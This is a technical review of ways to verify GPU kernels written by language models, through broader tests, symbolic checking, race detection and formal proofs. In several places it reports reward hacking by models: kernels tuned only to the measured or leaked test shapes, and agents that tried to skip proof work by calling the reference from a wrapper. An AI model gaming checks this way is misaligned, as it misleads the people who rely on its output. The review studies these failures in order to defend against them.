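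At the known settings, 53 kernels were at least 5% faster than the starting kernel. For 16 of them, the gain did not carry over:

| Reason | Kernels |
|---|---|
| The model had tuned the code for the measured settings | 9 |
| The method suited the measured sizes or values and little else | 3 |
| The output was wrong | 2 |
| The hardware left no room for a speedup at the new setting | 2 |

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one of the two wrong kernels, with code only for dimensions 8, 16 and 32. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the other, which used a slightly wrong constant in code for a prime number that the search never tried. At the known settings, these kernels were 10.6 and 36.5 times as fast as the starting kernels.

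The 12 overfitted but correct kernels would pass any correctness test, however broad. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a Fourier transform with a fast branch for size 32 and a slow method for every other size. It ran at 2.95 times the starting kernel's speed on the known sizes and 0.23 times on the new one. If the contract requires speed at many shapes, the suite has to check both the kernel's output and its speed at private shapes.

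The choice of hidden shape affected what the test caught. In two tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote special branches for powers of two such as 256 and 1,024. Gallego's hidden sizes in those tasks were 192 and 1,536, so the branches did not apply and the test exposed them. In three other tasks, the description accidentally revealed the hidden setting, and models wrote branches for it. When Gallego repeated those tasks with and without the hint, the four branches that had depended on the hint disappeared in the runs without it. In one case, the speed at the hidden setting fell from 2.31 times the starting kernel's speed to 0.68 times.

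Only 2 of 53 kernels (3.8%) gave wrong answers, compared with 18.1% in the Triton corpus, but the two rates are hard to compare. Gallego's models were newer and were instructed to write code that works for general settings. Each kernel was also tested on just one hidden setting, and each model had only one run per task.

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* provides some further evidence that models do not, by default, write kernels that fail at particular sizes. About the same share of the models' kernels passed at each input size tested. Each prompt named the size, and the kernels did not come from a search that rewarded speed at a few settings and ignored the rest.

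### Which faults broader coverage catches

Testing more shapes catches kernels that give wrong results at other shapes, but it doesn't catch shortcuts that apply only at the original test shape. Zhang and colleagues measured the problem of these shortcuts in May 2026 with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their new input values affected the results on 14% of the 250 problems. On single operations, the new values reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17.

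Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code of 453 kernels that passed the tests with new values and were still faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six kernels. On review, two were ordinary kernels with fixed loop lengths, and the other four were the shortcuts described earlier.

| Fault | What catches it | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at other shapes | New shapes | At most 420 of about 2,320 Triton kernels; 37 of 213 CUDA kernels |
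| Correct everywhere but fast only where measured | Timing at private shapes | 12 of Gallego's 53 faster kernels |
| A shortcut for certain values at the timed shape | New values at that shape | No separate count; new values affected 14% of problems |
| Missing part of the computation | Inputs that make the missing part larger than the tolerance | No separate count |
| A constant output that is correct | Nothing, because the task is at fault | Included in the close to 90 flawed tasks out of 200 |

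The evidence is weakest for partial kernels. Some of the 608 kernels that failed on varied values may have skipped part of the work, but Shah and Shrestha's counts do not separate them from kernels with overflow or poor precision. Testing more shapes does not always catch a partial kernel. The softmax kernel that worked on chunks of 1,024 elements passed because its outputs were smaller than the tolerance, so it would also have passed at 50 more shapes with similarly long rows. A row with the same large value in two different chunks would have exposed it.

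## Bugs that sampled inputs miss

Tests with well-chosen shapes, formats and values can still miss a fault if a later operation erases the error for almost every random value. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) works through one such fault in a kernel that KernelBench's check had accepted.

### A sum that leaves out half its rows

The task applies a transposed convolution to a batch of images, takes the minimum across 16 channels at each position, sums each column over its 64 rows, applies the GELU activation function and adds a bias. A language model merged the minimum and the sum into one CUDA kernel.

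The threads of each block hold partial sums, which a loop should add in pairs until 32 remain for the final addition. The model's loop stops one step early, leaving 64. The final addition still reads only 32 of them, so each output depends on 32 rows instead of 64.

GELU hides the mistake when the benchmark's random inputs are used. It multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal number is below x, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost 0. With these inputs, the convolution's outputs center on 0, so the smallest of 16 is nearly always negative. The correct sum and the wrong one are then both far below 0, and GELU turns both into almost 0.

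| Case | Sum of 32 rows | Sum of 64 rows | Difference after GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical random input | −7 | −14 | About 10⁻¹¹ |
| Near the tolerance | −2.7 | −5.4 | 0.009 |
| Every value is 0.1 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

At a tolerance of 0.01, the check can detect the fault only if the sum of 32 rows exceeds about −2.7. Biberstein and colleagues simulated 400,000 output locations, and the sum never exceeded −3.7. The largest difference between the two programs was 0.0005. One random draw produces 8,192 of these sums, so the simulation covered the equivalent of about 49 draws, nearly ten times as many as KernelBench uses. Drawing more inputs from the same distribution would therefore hardly improve the chance of detecting the fault.

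Some changes to the input distribution would also miss the fault. Reversing the inputs' signs, which exposed the most faults for Zhang and colleagues, still leaves the smallest of the 16 values negative. Enlarging the inputs makes the sums even lower. A test that sets the images to zero and the convolution's own bias to 0.1 does expose the fault, but a tester would have to think of trying those values.

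KernelBench's later fp32 tolerance of 0.0001 is smaller than the largest simulated difference, so the current check might reject this kernel on some runs. Rejection would depend on a few sums happening to land near the edge of GELU's flat region.

### One output location, every input

A differential test fixes one input and compares every output location. Biberstein and colleagues built a system, DIRIGO, that fixes one output location and compares the two programs there for every possible input. It works in five steps:

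1. **Record both programs.** DIRIGO runs the reference and the optimized version on a GPU and records each PyTorch operation and kernel launch.
2. **Match them.** It pairs up their inputs and outputs and removes the opening steps they share. Here both call PyTorch's own convolution, so the comparison starts from the convolution's output, M.
3. **Run the kernel on symbols.** Each instruction builds a formula instead of calculating a number. The thread and block numbers are symbols too, so one symbolic thread can stand for many of the kernel's 2,097,152 real ones. DIRIGO splits it in two where the code treats some threads differently. The median kernel needs only three.
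4. **Pick an output location and work backward.** DIRIGO substitutes formulas into each other until only input values remain.
5. **Ask a solver for a counterexample.** The solver, Z3, searches for input values that make the two formulas unequal, or proves that none exist.

For the GELU example, the question in the last step is whether these two expressions can ever differ:

GELU(S(64)) + b and GELU(S(32)) + b

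S(H) is the sum, over the first H rows, of the smallest channel value in M. The solver does not draw M from any distribution, so it can pick positive values, which make the two sums give different outputs. DIRIGO then searches for a counterexample with a large difference and runs both original programs on it. This check is needed because the solver treats functions such as tanh partly as unknowns, so it could return a counterexample that is impossible with the real functions.

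Once the location and the shapes are fixed, every index calculation reduces to a constant, so the solver has to handle only the arithmetic on the tensor's values. A formula for the whole output would contain many conditions on thread numbers, which tend to make Z3 time out.

The approach is useful only if checking a few output locations is enough to find a bug. Biberstein and colleagues hypothesize that kernel bugs show up on few inputs but affect many outputs. The GELU kernel fits this hypothesis because every one of its sums leaves out half the rows.

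### Faults in 6,988 accepted kernels

Biberstein and colleagues ran DIRIGO on 6,988 kernels from Sakana AI's archive, all written for KernelBench's Level 2 tasks, which combine several operations. The archive marks all of them as correct, but DIRIGO found faults in 600 (8.6%). The table also shows how many of those 600 were flagged by NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer, which checks a running program for invalid memory accesses and missing synchronization.

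| Kind of fault | Typical example | Kernels | Flagged by the sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronization | A thread reads shared data before another has finished writing it | 220 | 220 |
| Exchange within a warp (a group of 32 threads) | A thread reads a value from a thread that has already stopped | 73 | 14 |
| Memory access | A thread reads or writes past the end of a tensor | 81 | 58 |
| Wrong computation | The kernel skips an operation or uses the wrong constant | 226 | 3 |
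| Total | | 600 | 295 |

Kernels in the first three groups break the rules of CUDA but may still return the right answer on a particular GPU. The 226 wrong computations are the clearest evidence against sampling. For each one, a counterexample run on the real programs produced a difference well above the tolerance. They make up 3.2% of the archive's accepted kernels, and all of them can fail without a change in input shape.

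Many solutions in the archive are near-copies of each other, so the counts are not independent. In 135 of the 226 cases, the model dropped, added or reordered an operation, and all 135 come from three tasks. The inputs for those tasks probably let errors go undetected, as the GELU task's inputs do, so better inputs could expose many of the faults at once. The kernels date from early 2025 or before, so the 8.6% is weak evidence about what current models write.

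DIRIGO exposed 218 of the 226 wrong computations at the first location it tried. In all but 13 cases, every location in a random sample was wrong. These figures support the hypothesis, though they cover only bugs that DIRIGO found. DIRIGO would probably have missed a bug that affected one location in a million, so the count would not include it.

Choosing which locations to check first helps find rarer bugs. DIRIGO starts with locations that the first and last threads write, then covers each branch of the kernel. One bug affected about 0.1% of locations, and DIRIGO reached an affected location after checking 1,289. Checking from the start of the tensor had not reached one after 9,083.

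DIRIGO reported 97.3% of the 600 bugs within two minutes. Proving a kernel correct takes longer, because the solver has to check every location. DIRIGO found no bug in 3,341 kernels after checking at least five locations in each, and it went on to check 1,646 kernels completely. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that the slowest complete check would take seven years.

### What a complete check leaves out

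Even the 1,646 proofs depend on simplifications. DIRIGO treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, which never round or overflow, so it would miss two faults described earlier: a softmax kernel that does not subtract the row's largest element, and an fp16 running total that stops changing. By default, DIRIGO also accepts a common approximation of GELU and CUDA's faster, less precise math functions as equal to the originals.

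Each proof covers one set of shapes, so a proof at 4096 by 4096 would not reveal that the textbook matrix multiplication fails at 33 by 33.

DIRIGO also requires a program to perform the same sequence of operations whatever values its tensors contain. It tests this by recording a few runs with different tensors, so the proofs still depend on one assumption checked only by sampling.

DIRIGO reached no verdict on many programs. It could not handle 1,872 (27%) because they broke its assumptions or used GPU instructions that the prototype does not support, and it ran out of time on another 1,175. In 221 cases, the solver reported a difference that DIRIGO could not reproduce on the real programs, and Biberstein and colleagues left those out of the 600. Of the 3,941 kernels that did get a verdict, 15% had a fault.

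### Options that no test changes

Many operators take options besides tensors, such as the dimension to sum over. A benchmark task usually tests only one value of each option, so a kernel that ignores an option can still pass.

*Racer*, which also checks kernels with symbolic formulas, found such a fault in FlagGems, a library of Triton kernels. Its log-softmax always normalizes along the last dimension, even when the caller asks for another. For a 2 by 3 matrix of zeros, normalizing each column should give ln(1/2), or −0.69, everywhere, but normalizing each row gives ln(1/3), or −1.10. The mistake would not show up on a square matrix of zeros, because the rows and columns have the same length.

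Options can also turn a small input into a very large calculation. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026), a tool that generates operator arguments to look for memory errors, tested PyTorch's transposed convolution with a stride of 200 in both directions. The input measured 10 × 40,000 × 2, or only 800,000 numbers. With that stride, the number of elements to process did not fit in a 32-bit integer, and PyTorch's code truncated it. The GPU threads then wrote outside the memory that PyTorch had reserved, and Python did not report an error.

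### Gradients

Training also needs a backward kernel, which calculates how the loss changes with each input. A test that compares only forward outputs never runs it. Shah and Shrestha's gradient gate, described in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, compares each gradient with a finite difference, an estimate made by changing the input slightly. They could not use the gate in the audit, but they ran it on their own kernels.

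Squared ReLU returns x² for positive x and 0 otherwise. At 3.01 and 2.99 it returns 9.0601 and 8.9401. Dividing the difference by 0.02, the gap between the inputs, gives 6, the correct gradient at x = 3. If a backward kernel omitted the factor of 2, it would return 3, but the forward output would still be correct. The test should use fp64, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers loses most of the digits that fp32 keeps.

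Comparing gradients can miss out-of-bounds writes. *Racer* found a backward kernel for squared ReLU, in the flash-linear-attention library, that works in blocks of 4,096 elements and writes all 4,096 results even if the tensor has only 64. The 64 gradients are correct, but the other 4,032 writes land in memory that may belong to another tensor.

### Inputs changed in place and leftover memory

A kernel can also return the right output but corrupt its input. Suppose a ReLU kernel overwrites its input, (−2, 3), with the correct output, (0, 3). If the reference then runs on the same tensor, it also returns (0, 3), because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once. Many networks later add the original input to such an output. The sum should be (−2, 6), but the overwritten input makes it (0, 6). The saved-copy test described earlier would catch this.

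Values left in memory can make a kernel's result wrong. In one reduction kernel that *Racer* examined, each block adds its partial sum to an output cell that was never set to zero. If the correct sum is 10 and the cell held 3 from an earlier use, the result is 13. Newly allocated memory often contains zeros during a test, so the kernel passes. Filling the memory with NaN beforehand makes the kernel fail every time.

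### Settings that fail only together

Some bugs appear only with a particular combination of shape, number format and layout. *TENSURE* (Mahathevan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one in TACO, a compiler that generates code for sparse tensors, which store only their nonzero values. TACO computed a weighted sum of a matrix's rows correctly when it stored the result as an ordinary dense vector, but incorrectly when it used a sparse format. In the sparse version, the code did not return to the start of the output before adding the second row. With the rows (4, 16, 0) and (5, 0, 0), the first three outputs would be (4, 16, 0) instead of (9, 16, 0). A kernel writer who supports several storage formats can make the same mistake.

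A suite may also vary fewer settings than its description suggests. For example, Sarkar's generator supports bf16 but the Python client does not, so the tests used fp16 instead and covered no combination involving bf16.

### Sizes past 32-bit indexing

Many kernels store an element's position in a 32-bit integer. A signed 32-bit integer can hold values up to 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion. In a matrix with 65,536 columns, row 32,768 starts at position 2³¹, which is one past that limit, so the stored position wraps around to a negative number. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports that four kernels crashed on a 65,536 by 65,536 matrix for this reason.

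A crash at least tells the user that something is wrong. Niimi (2026), in *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range*, found that PyTorch's batched matrix multiplication on Apple GPUs can fail without one. The result depends on size and layout together. In PyTorch 2.14:

- If the output has more than 2³² elements and one input is a transposed view, the whole output is wrong. It equals what a program would get by ignoring that input's strides.
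- Otherwise, a view with at least 2³¹ elements raises an error.
- A contiguous input with more than 2³² elements gives correct results up to that point and wrong ones after it, because the position wraps around to the start.

A slightly larger problem can therefore silently return a wrong answer where a smaller one raises an error. Gradients can also be wrong even when the forward pass is correct. Two Apple machines gave identical results, while an NVIDIA A100 was correct in all 2,530 runs, so the fault lies in PyTorch's Apple backend.

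Ordinary programs can reach these sizes. With 32 attention heads and a context of 4,096 tokens, the table of attention scores has exactly 2³² elements at a batch size of 8 and passes the limit at 9. Niimi also ran one oversized batch through a public text classifier. A third of the outputs were corrupted, and the classifier put all of those inputs in the same class. Overall accuracy fell by only 7 points, which a user could easily blame on a weak model.

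Such tests take too much memory to include in every step of a training run, since one fp32 tensor of 2³² elements takes 17 GB, not counting the reference. A suite can run them once on a kernel that has passed all the other tests, or the contract can exclude such sizes, as the earlier softmax contract does.

### Behavior tied to one rare value

A kernel may also behave differently when an input has one exact value. The hardshrink kernel described earlier does so by accident at its threshold of 0.5. *Racer* places seven of its bugs in this group, including some involving special labels that mark elements for a loss function to ignore. Code could also treat one value differently on purpose.

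Random tests almost never reach a branch that depends on a specific input value, unless the tester can guess that value. An fp32 number has about 4.3 billion possible bit patterns. If a branch depends on one pattern at one position in the tensor, a million tests with random patterns have about a 0.02% chance of reaching it. Values drawn from a normal distribution may never reach it. The chance is much smaller still if the branch depends on two numbers at once. A tester can reasonably guess a threshold or a reserved label from the operator's documentation, but an arbitrary value appears only in the kernel's code, so finding it requires reading or analyzing that code.

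### What better generators could find

Fuzzers, which generate test inputs automatically, have found few of the known bugs in deep learning libraries. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang, 2023) collected 627 user-reported bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow. The three fuzzers it evaluated could test the functions affected by 257 of these bugs, and found 22. The same team extended the study to seven fuzzers in 2025, and according to Sarkar, these together caught 6.5% of real bugs.

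These rates do not predict how well a kernel test suite would do, because the bugs had already escaped the libraries' own tests and many caused crashes or slow code rather than wrong numbers. The fuzzers in the first study missed bugs partly because two of the three never changed an integer argument to a value above 1,024 and none generated NaN. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues added a simple generator of boundary values and unusual data types. The fuzzers had found 10, 8 and 4 bugs, and the generator found 12, 12 and 14 more.

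Fuzzers also missed bugs for reasons unrelated to the inputs. The most common single cause was that a fuzzer raised no alarm when results were inconsistent. Some bugs appeared only when a program called several functions in sequence, but the fuzzers tested one function at a time.

A generator can also use earlier results to choose new inputs. *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection* (2026) suggests changing one property at a time, such as a dimension or the dtype, and checking the output after each change. A search that kept the changes that increased the difference from the reference could plausibly find the GELU bug, because some random inputs already produce a small difference. It would not help find a bug triggered only by an arbitrary rare value, because every nearby input gives a difference of exactly zero.

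*Racer*'s bug study gives a rough idea of how far better inputs could go. It covers 82 bugs in 23 production libraries. For each bug, the researchers judged whether a test could find it by trying every possible tensor value, given the right shape and settings and an independent reference. The answer was yes for 47. The other 35 would remain:

| Why the test still misses the bug | Bugs | What could expose it |
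|---|---|---|
| The result depends on leftover memory, or on a layout or setting that the test keeps fixed | 11 | Filling memory with NaN, and varying layouts and options |
| The kernel reads outside a tensor | 7 | A memory checker |
| The kernel writes outside its output | 6 | Known values placed around the output and checked afterward |
| The error is smaller than the tolerance | 6 | A tighter comparison or a symbolic proof |
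| Threads interfere with each other | 4 | Race detection |
| The kernel changes unused padding | 1 | A comparison of the padding |

A better generator could catch some of the bugs in the first row by varying layouts and options. Catching those in the remaining rows mostly requires changing what the test observes. For example, one FlagGems normalization kernel adds a small constant ε where it should subtract it, so its variance is too large by 2ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a variance of 1, the error is 0.002%, and a tolerance loose enough for ordinary rounding can accept that error on every typical input.

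## Race testing and proofs of equivalence

A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing in the code fixes the order. The output can then depend on which thread accesses the location first. A test controls the kernel's input but not this order, so a kernel could pass a test on every possible input and still return a wrong answer on the next run.

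Suppose a softmax kernel uses one thread per element. Each thread writes its exponential to shared memory, the on-chip memory that all threads in a block can access. It waits at a barrier until the others have written theirs, then adds up the row's exponentials and divides its own by the sum. For the row (0, 0), both exponentials are 1 and both outputs are 0.5. Without the barrier, the first thread may read the second thread's memory location before the second thread has written to it. If that location still holds 0, the first output is 1/(1 + 0) = 1.

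If this happens once in 10,000 launches, a suite of 50 tests has about a 0.5% chance of triggering it, while a training run that launches the kernel a million times would trigger it about 100 times. On some hardware it may never happen. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) reports races in three of the seven kernels in a widely cited NVIDIA tutorial. These kernels rely on the 32 threads of a warp staying in step, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

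### Repeated runs and Compute Sanitizer

The least demanding race test runs a kernel several times on the same input and compares the outputs bit for bit, as AutoKernel does with three runs. To measure how many faults this exposes, *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) had an agent put one synchronization fault into each of many kernels, for example by deleting a barrier or making several threads write to the same location. Repeated runs exposed 90 of the 143 faulty kernels that still ran, and adding random delays exposed two more.

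The other 51 escaped for three reasons:

- In 28, the race never changed the final output.
- In 20, the race was between threads of the same warp, which the team's tool cannot delay separately.
- In 3, the fault was in code that never ran.

Repeated runs may work less well on races that nobody planted deliberately. Of four problems the team later found in published systems, three appeared consistently only with delays.

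NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer* checks a running program's memory accesses instead of its output. Its four tools need no special compiler settings: memcheck detects accesses outside a tensor, racecheck detects races, initcheck detects reads of unwritten memory, and synccheck detects misused barriers. By default, the sanitizer runs only memcheck and returns the exit code for success even after finding errors. Users can change both defaults, which can otherwise cause an automated suite to pass a faulty kernel.

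Racecheck flagged the softmax kernel with a missing barrier that KernelBench had accepted, but it has limits:

- According to NVIDIA, it checks only shared memory. It therefore misses races in global memory, the large memory that all blocks can access.
- It checks only the run it watches, so it can't find a race in the code for partial tiles if the test has no partial tile.
- It may raise false alarms. Martínez and Sorensen saw it report races in NVIDIA's own fast matrix multiplications.

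The sanitizer can also miss reads outside an array. In an example from Driscoll and colleagues, 64 threads read from a shared array of 48 elements. Current GPUs return zeros for the extra reads, so the output is right, but future hardware may behave differently.

Some races are harmless. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) presents a sigmoid kernel by GPT-4.1 in which several blocks can write the same leftover outputs when the length is not a multiple of 4. Racecheck did not report the race, which is unsurprising because it checks only shared memory and the outputs are in global memory. In the code as printed, the blocks overlap only if each has one or two threads, and they all write the same value to each output, so comparing outputs would not detect the race.

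Tools that track every access can catch races in global memory, but *SuperCollider* (2026), which describes a race detector from NVIDIA, reports that existing tools can use more than nine times the memory or run 1,000 times slower. The new detector instead delays individual accesses. Stephenson, Damani and colleagues prove that its core detectors raise no false alarms under a simplified model of GPU memory. The method requires compiling the kernel with a modified CUDA compiler.

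### Delaying chosen memory operations

RESOLVE also uses delays but works on compiled NVIDIA programs, so the kernel can be in any language. The race test has three stages:

1. **Count.** The tool counts the kernel's memory accesses to decide how many it can record.
2. **Trace.** It records the accesses of a random sample of blocks and finds pairs that touch the same memory, where at least one is a write.
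3. **Delay.** It reruns the kernel on the same input and stalls threads at random around those accesses, for up to 5,000 clock cycles. It then compares the result with an undisturbed run.

The comparison covers all memory, not just the output, and requires an exact match. A barrier may already keep the two accesses in a pair found in the second stage in order, so the tool reports a problem only if the result changes.

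Testing took hours per kernel when the team placed delays at random. With tracing, the median across 14 kernels was 88 seconds, and the range was about 1 to 19 minutes. Of the 100 KernelBench kernels the team traced, 41 needed no delays because no two threads accessed the same memory in a conflicting way.

The team adapts ten families of inputs to each operation. They include constant and sparse tensors, special marker values, awkward magnitudes, cancellation and quantization boundaries. They also include the ties, indices, masks and lengths that determine which branch a kernel takes. Varying the values helps race tests detect errors, because a thread that reads a stale value still gives the right answer if the old and new values are both 0.

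The test cannot delay asynchronous copies, which move data while a thread does other work, or individual threads within a warp. It also assumes fixed shapes, so a clean result at one size does not rule out a race at another.

Vedadi Gargary and colleagues also reject every kernel whose output varies between runs, even if each output is accurate. Only one of their 100 kernels adds floating-point numbers in whatever order its threads finish. In the audit of Triton kernels described earlier, however, the output of 126 kernels (4.9%) varied between runs.

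### Four problems in mega-kernels

A mega-kernel combines a large part of a model into one kernel, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. The race test found four previously unreported problems in three mega-kernels, and agents then repaired all four.

| Mega-kernel | What depends on timing | Change in running time after repair |
|---|---|---|
| LUCE | One block resets a barrier's counters while others may already be arriving | −1.4% |
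| LUCE | Several attention blocks write to the same temporary memory | −1.6% |
| FlashMoE | Which tokens the kernel drops when an expert is full | +0.8% |
| FastMoE | Which tokens the kernel drops when an expert is full | +10.5% |

The two LUCE problems are clearly bugs. The other two systems are for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small networks called experts. If an expert has room for two tokens and three arrive, the kernel drops whichever arrives last, so the same text can give different results. Every reference implementation that the team knew of always drops the same tokens, but neither system's paper mentions the difference. Whether this is a bug depends on whether the kernel's contract requires it to drop the same tokens every time.

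All four problems involve separate blocks using global memory, which racecheck does not check. Only the barrier problem appeared reliably without delays.

### From a race test to a proof

A kernel that passes the race test may still compute the wrong function. If its output already matches the reference bit for bit on every test, Vedadi Gargary and colleagues accept it. Otherwise they try to prove that the two programs are mathematically equivalent:

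1. An agent rewrites the kernel and the reference with as little parallelism as possible, usually down to a single thread. Each rewrite must match its original bit for bit on every test input.
2. An agent translates both rewrites into Kuiper, a language in which a computer can check proofs about GPU code. The translations must also match bit for bit.
3. An agent writes a mathematical specification from the reference alone, so the kernel cannot influence the standard it has to meet.
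4. An agent proves that both Kuiper programs satisfy the specification, treating numbers as real numbers that never round.

No step uses a tolerance. The method can also catch errors that rarely show in the output. A faithful rewrite of the GELU kernel that summed only half its rows would keep the mistake, so the proof would fail.

The bit-for-bit comparisons are the weak points because they still use sampled inputs. If a kernel fails at one rare value and the agent's rewrite omits the branch that handles it, the rewrite would pass any test that didn't sample that value. The proof would then apply to a program without the fault.

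The team had GPT-5.6 Sol write a kernel for each of KernelBench's 100 Level 1 tasks, retrying until every kernel passed the benchmark's own tests.

| Result | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Same bits as the reference | 15 |
| Wrong, because the kernel was empty | 2 |
| Proved equivalent | 11 |
| Undecided | 3 |
| Not taken through the proof | 69 |

There may be more than two wrong kernels, since the team did not attempt proofs for 69. The two known ones are for the activation functions ELU and hardtanh. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues cite them as evidence against tolerances, but a tighter tolerance might not have helped. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged, and hardtanh leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged. If the benchmark draws inputs between 0 and 1, as it does for ReLU, code that launches an empty kernel and returns its input matches the reference exactly for both functions, though it would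 fail on an input of −2.

Two of the undecided kernels use GPU instructions that Kuiper does not yet support. The third replaces the exponential in a sigmoid with a polynomial. The polynomial may be accurate enough, but it is a different function, so no proof of exact equivalence exists.

The median kernel took 143 minutes and 5.7 million tokens, mostly for the specification and proof. The team also validated three fast kernels for a language-model block, written in CUTLASS, Gluon and Triton. These kernels use asynchronous copies and specialized matrix instructions, which most proof tools cannot handle directly. The mega-kernels were harder. Among them, the full process succeeded only for the repaired FastMoE kernel, which matched its reference bit for bit and needed no proof.

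### Kuiper, ProofWright and Volta

Martínez and Sorensen had agents write kernels in Kuiper from the start. Kuiper's type system rules out races and invalid memory accesses, and a tool converts the finished program to CUDA. With some human guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 produced the 100 verified kernels mentioned earlier, one for each Level 1 task. The paper's text reports 14 proofs of exact equality, but its appendix marks 22 kernels as exact. The rest are correct up to rounding. The kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA in speed.

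ProofWright, a system by Chatterjee and colleagues, starts from finished CUDA code. An agent adds notes stating which memory each thread may read or write, and a program called VerCors checks them. Two threads can read a location at the same time, but a thread that writes to it must have sole access. If the notes pass, the kernel has no race and no invalid access, as long as the program that launches it meets the stated conditions.

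This worked for 74 of 100 kernels written by Claude Sonnet 4, taking about three minutes each on average. In 17 of the other 26 cases, the solver failed on notes that looked reasonable, and in 9 the agent could not find suitable notes, so those kernels are not necessarily faulty. ProofWright also proved that 14 kernels compute the right function, all of them simple operations such as ReLU, in which each thread produces one output from the matching input.

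Driscoll and colleagues' tool, Volta, runs compiled code with symbols in place of numbers, which gives a formula for each output. For the first output of a two-element softmax, the reference and a stable kernel might give

e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁) and e^(x₀ − m) / (e^(x₀ − m) + e^(x₁ − m))

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^m gives the first, so they are equal for all inputs. Volta follows the threads in only one order. If it finds no race or deadlock in that order, a theorem guarantees that every other order gives the same formula.

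Volta verified matrix multiplications, convolutions and several versions of FlashAttention, and each comparison of formulas took under three minutes. Like DIRIGO, it fixes the shapes and treats floating-point numbers as real numbers. It also checks only the first block of each kernel, so it would miss a tail bug in the last block. It does not support square roots, so it can't verify most normalizations.

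| Method | Starts from | Shapes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuiper | A new program in Kuiper | Any that the proof allows | Verified kernels for 100 of 100 tasks |
| ProofWright | CUDA code | Any that meet the stated conditions | 74 of 100 kernels safe, including 14 proved equivalent |
| Volta | Compiled NVIDIA code | One set per check | Every race-free kernel the team tried |
| RESOLVE | Compiled NVIDIA code | One set per check | 11 of 14 attempted proofs |

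### What a proof over all shapes adds

The textbook matrix multiplication shows the difference between testing shapes and proving a result for all of them. It launches ⌊MN/1024⌋ blocks of 1,024 threads, where the brackets mean rounding down. To prove that every output has a thread, the author has to show that

1024 × ⌊MN/1024⌋ ≥ MN

The inequality 1,024 × ⌊MN / 1,024⌋ ≥ MN is false for M = N = 33, where the left side is 1,024 and the right side is 1,089. The proof therefore fails, and the programmer has to fix the code or add a condition that MN is a multiple of 1,024. If the program rounds up instead of down, the inequality holds for every M and N. No test suite could run every shape, since there are about 69 billion with M, N and K each between 1 and 4,096.

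A Kuiper proof can treat the dimensions as unknowns in this way. For example, the proof for Martínez and Sorensen's mean squared error kernel covers every positive length. Such a proof also covers every input value and every order of the threads, so it would catch an error in a branch that runs only for one rare number.

### What a proof leaves to trust

A proof shows only that code meets its specification, so it can miss an error in the specification itself. Chatterjee and colleagues use a language model for the last step, translating the verified mathematics into notes in the CUDA code, and check the result by hand. In their printed ReLU example, both the code and the note compute x + |x|/2 instead of (x + |x|)/2. For x = 2 that gives 3, while ReLU gives 2. This may just be a typo, but VerCors could accept the printed code because it matches the note.

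People need to review specifications, but these are usually much shorter than kernels, and a library can reuse them. Martínez and Sorensen's agents repeatedly tried to avoid their work, for example by calling the PyTorch reference from a wrapper. The team scanned the final code for commands that skip a proof, and a person reviewed every kernel.

A Kuiper proof also depends on the correctness of the proof checker, the conversion to CUDA, NVIDIA's compiler and the model of the hardware. Small unverified programs connect the kernels to PyTorch, and a few technical lemmas in Kuiper still lack proofs. But all the kernels share these tools, so fixing an error in a tool benefits every kernel.

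Numerical error is the largest gap. For most kernels, Kuiper proves only that the output approximates the correct real number, without bounding the error. Its rule for addition, which applies in any precision, is that if x approximates r and y approximates s, then x + y approximates r + s. A kernel that adds 4,096 ones in fp16 could therefore pass verification even though its total gets stuck at 2,048, half the correct sum. A verified kernel still needs numerical tests on long rows, large values and low-precision formats.

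### Can testing be enough?

At a workshop in June 2026, Martínez and Sorensen called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for generated kernels. They argue that there are too many combinations of shapes, settings and values to cover, and that a model can exploit any difference between the tests and the intended behavior. They accept that more varied shapes and inputs would help, but doubt that a suite can find the bugs and avoid false alarms while remaining practical to run.

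Vedadi Gargary and colleagues are more positive about comparison with a reference, which they describe as "often effective" for machine-learning kernels because a kernel's behavior depends mostly on shapes, dtypes, layouts and other settings that testers can sample systematically. They see races and tolerances as the main remaining problems. Martínez and Sorensen also co-wrote RESOLVE, so this is a difference of emphasis more than a dispute between rival groups.

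Much of the evidence for the stricter view is about KernelBench's check rather than testing in general. Better inputs would expose the all-zero softmax, and a tolerance based on rounding would accept the textbook matrix-vector kernel. The argument about hidden triggers is much stronger, because a model could write a branch that no practical number of random tests would reach. The RESOLVE paper also does not report how many faults a systematic suite finds, which is a key measurement for the case for testing.

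How much evidence of correctness a kernel needs depends on where it came from. If its author had no incentive to exploit gaps in the tests, most faults are accidents, and passing a broad test suite with a race test is a reasonable basis for using the kernel. If the kernel came from a model that was rewarded for passing that suite, a pass is weaker evidence, because training also rewarded kernels with faults the suite misses.

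### When to add each check

| Check | Cost per kernel | When it is worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | A few extra launches | For every kernel, including during training |
| Compute Sanitizer | A slower run for each tool | After a kernel passes the other tests, at small boundary shapes |
| Delays | About 88 seconds | For the kernel that a search selects, especially if its blocks share global memory |
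| Volta | A few minutes | For matrix multiplication, convolution or attention at a fixed shape |
| RESOLVE's full process | About 2.4 hours and 5.7 million tokens | For widely used kernels, or ones from a model trained against the tests |

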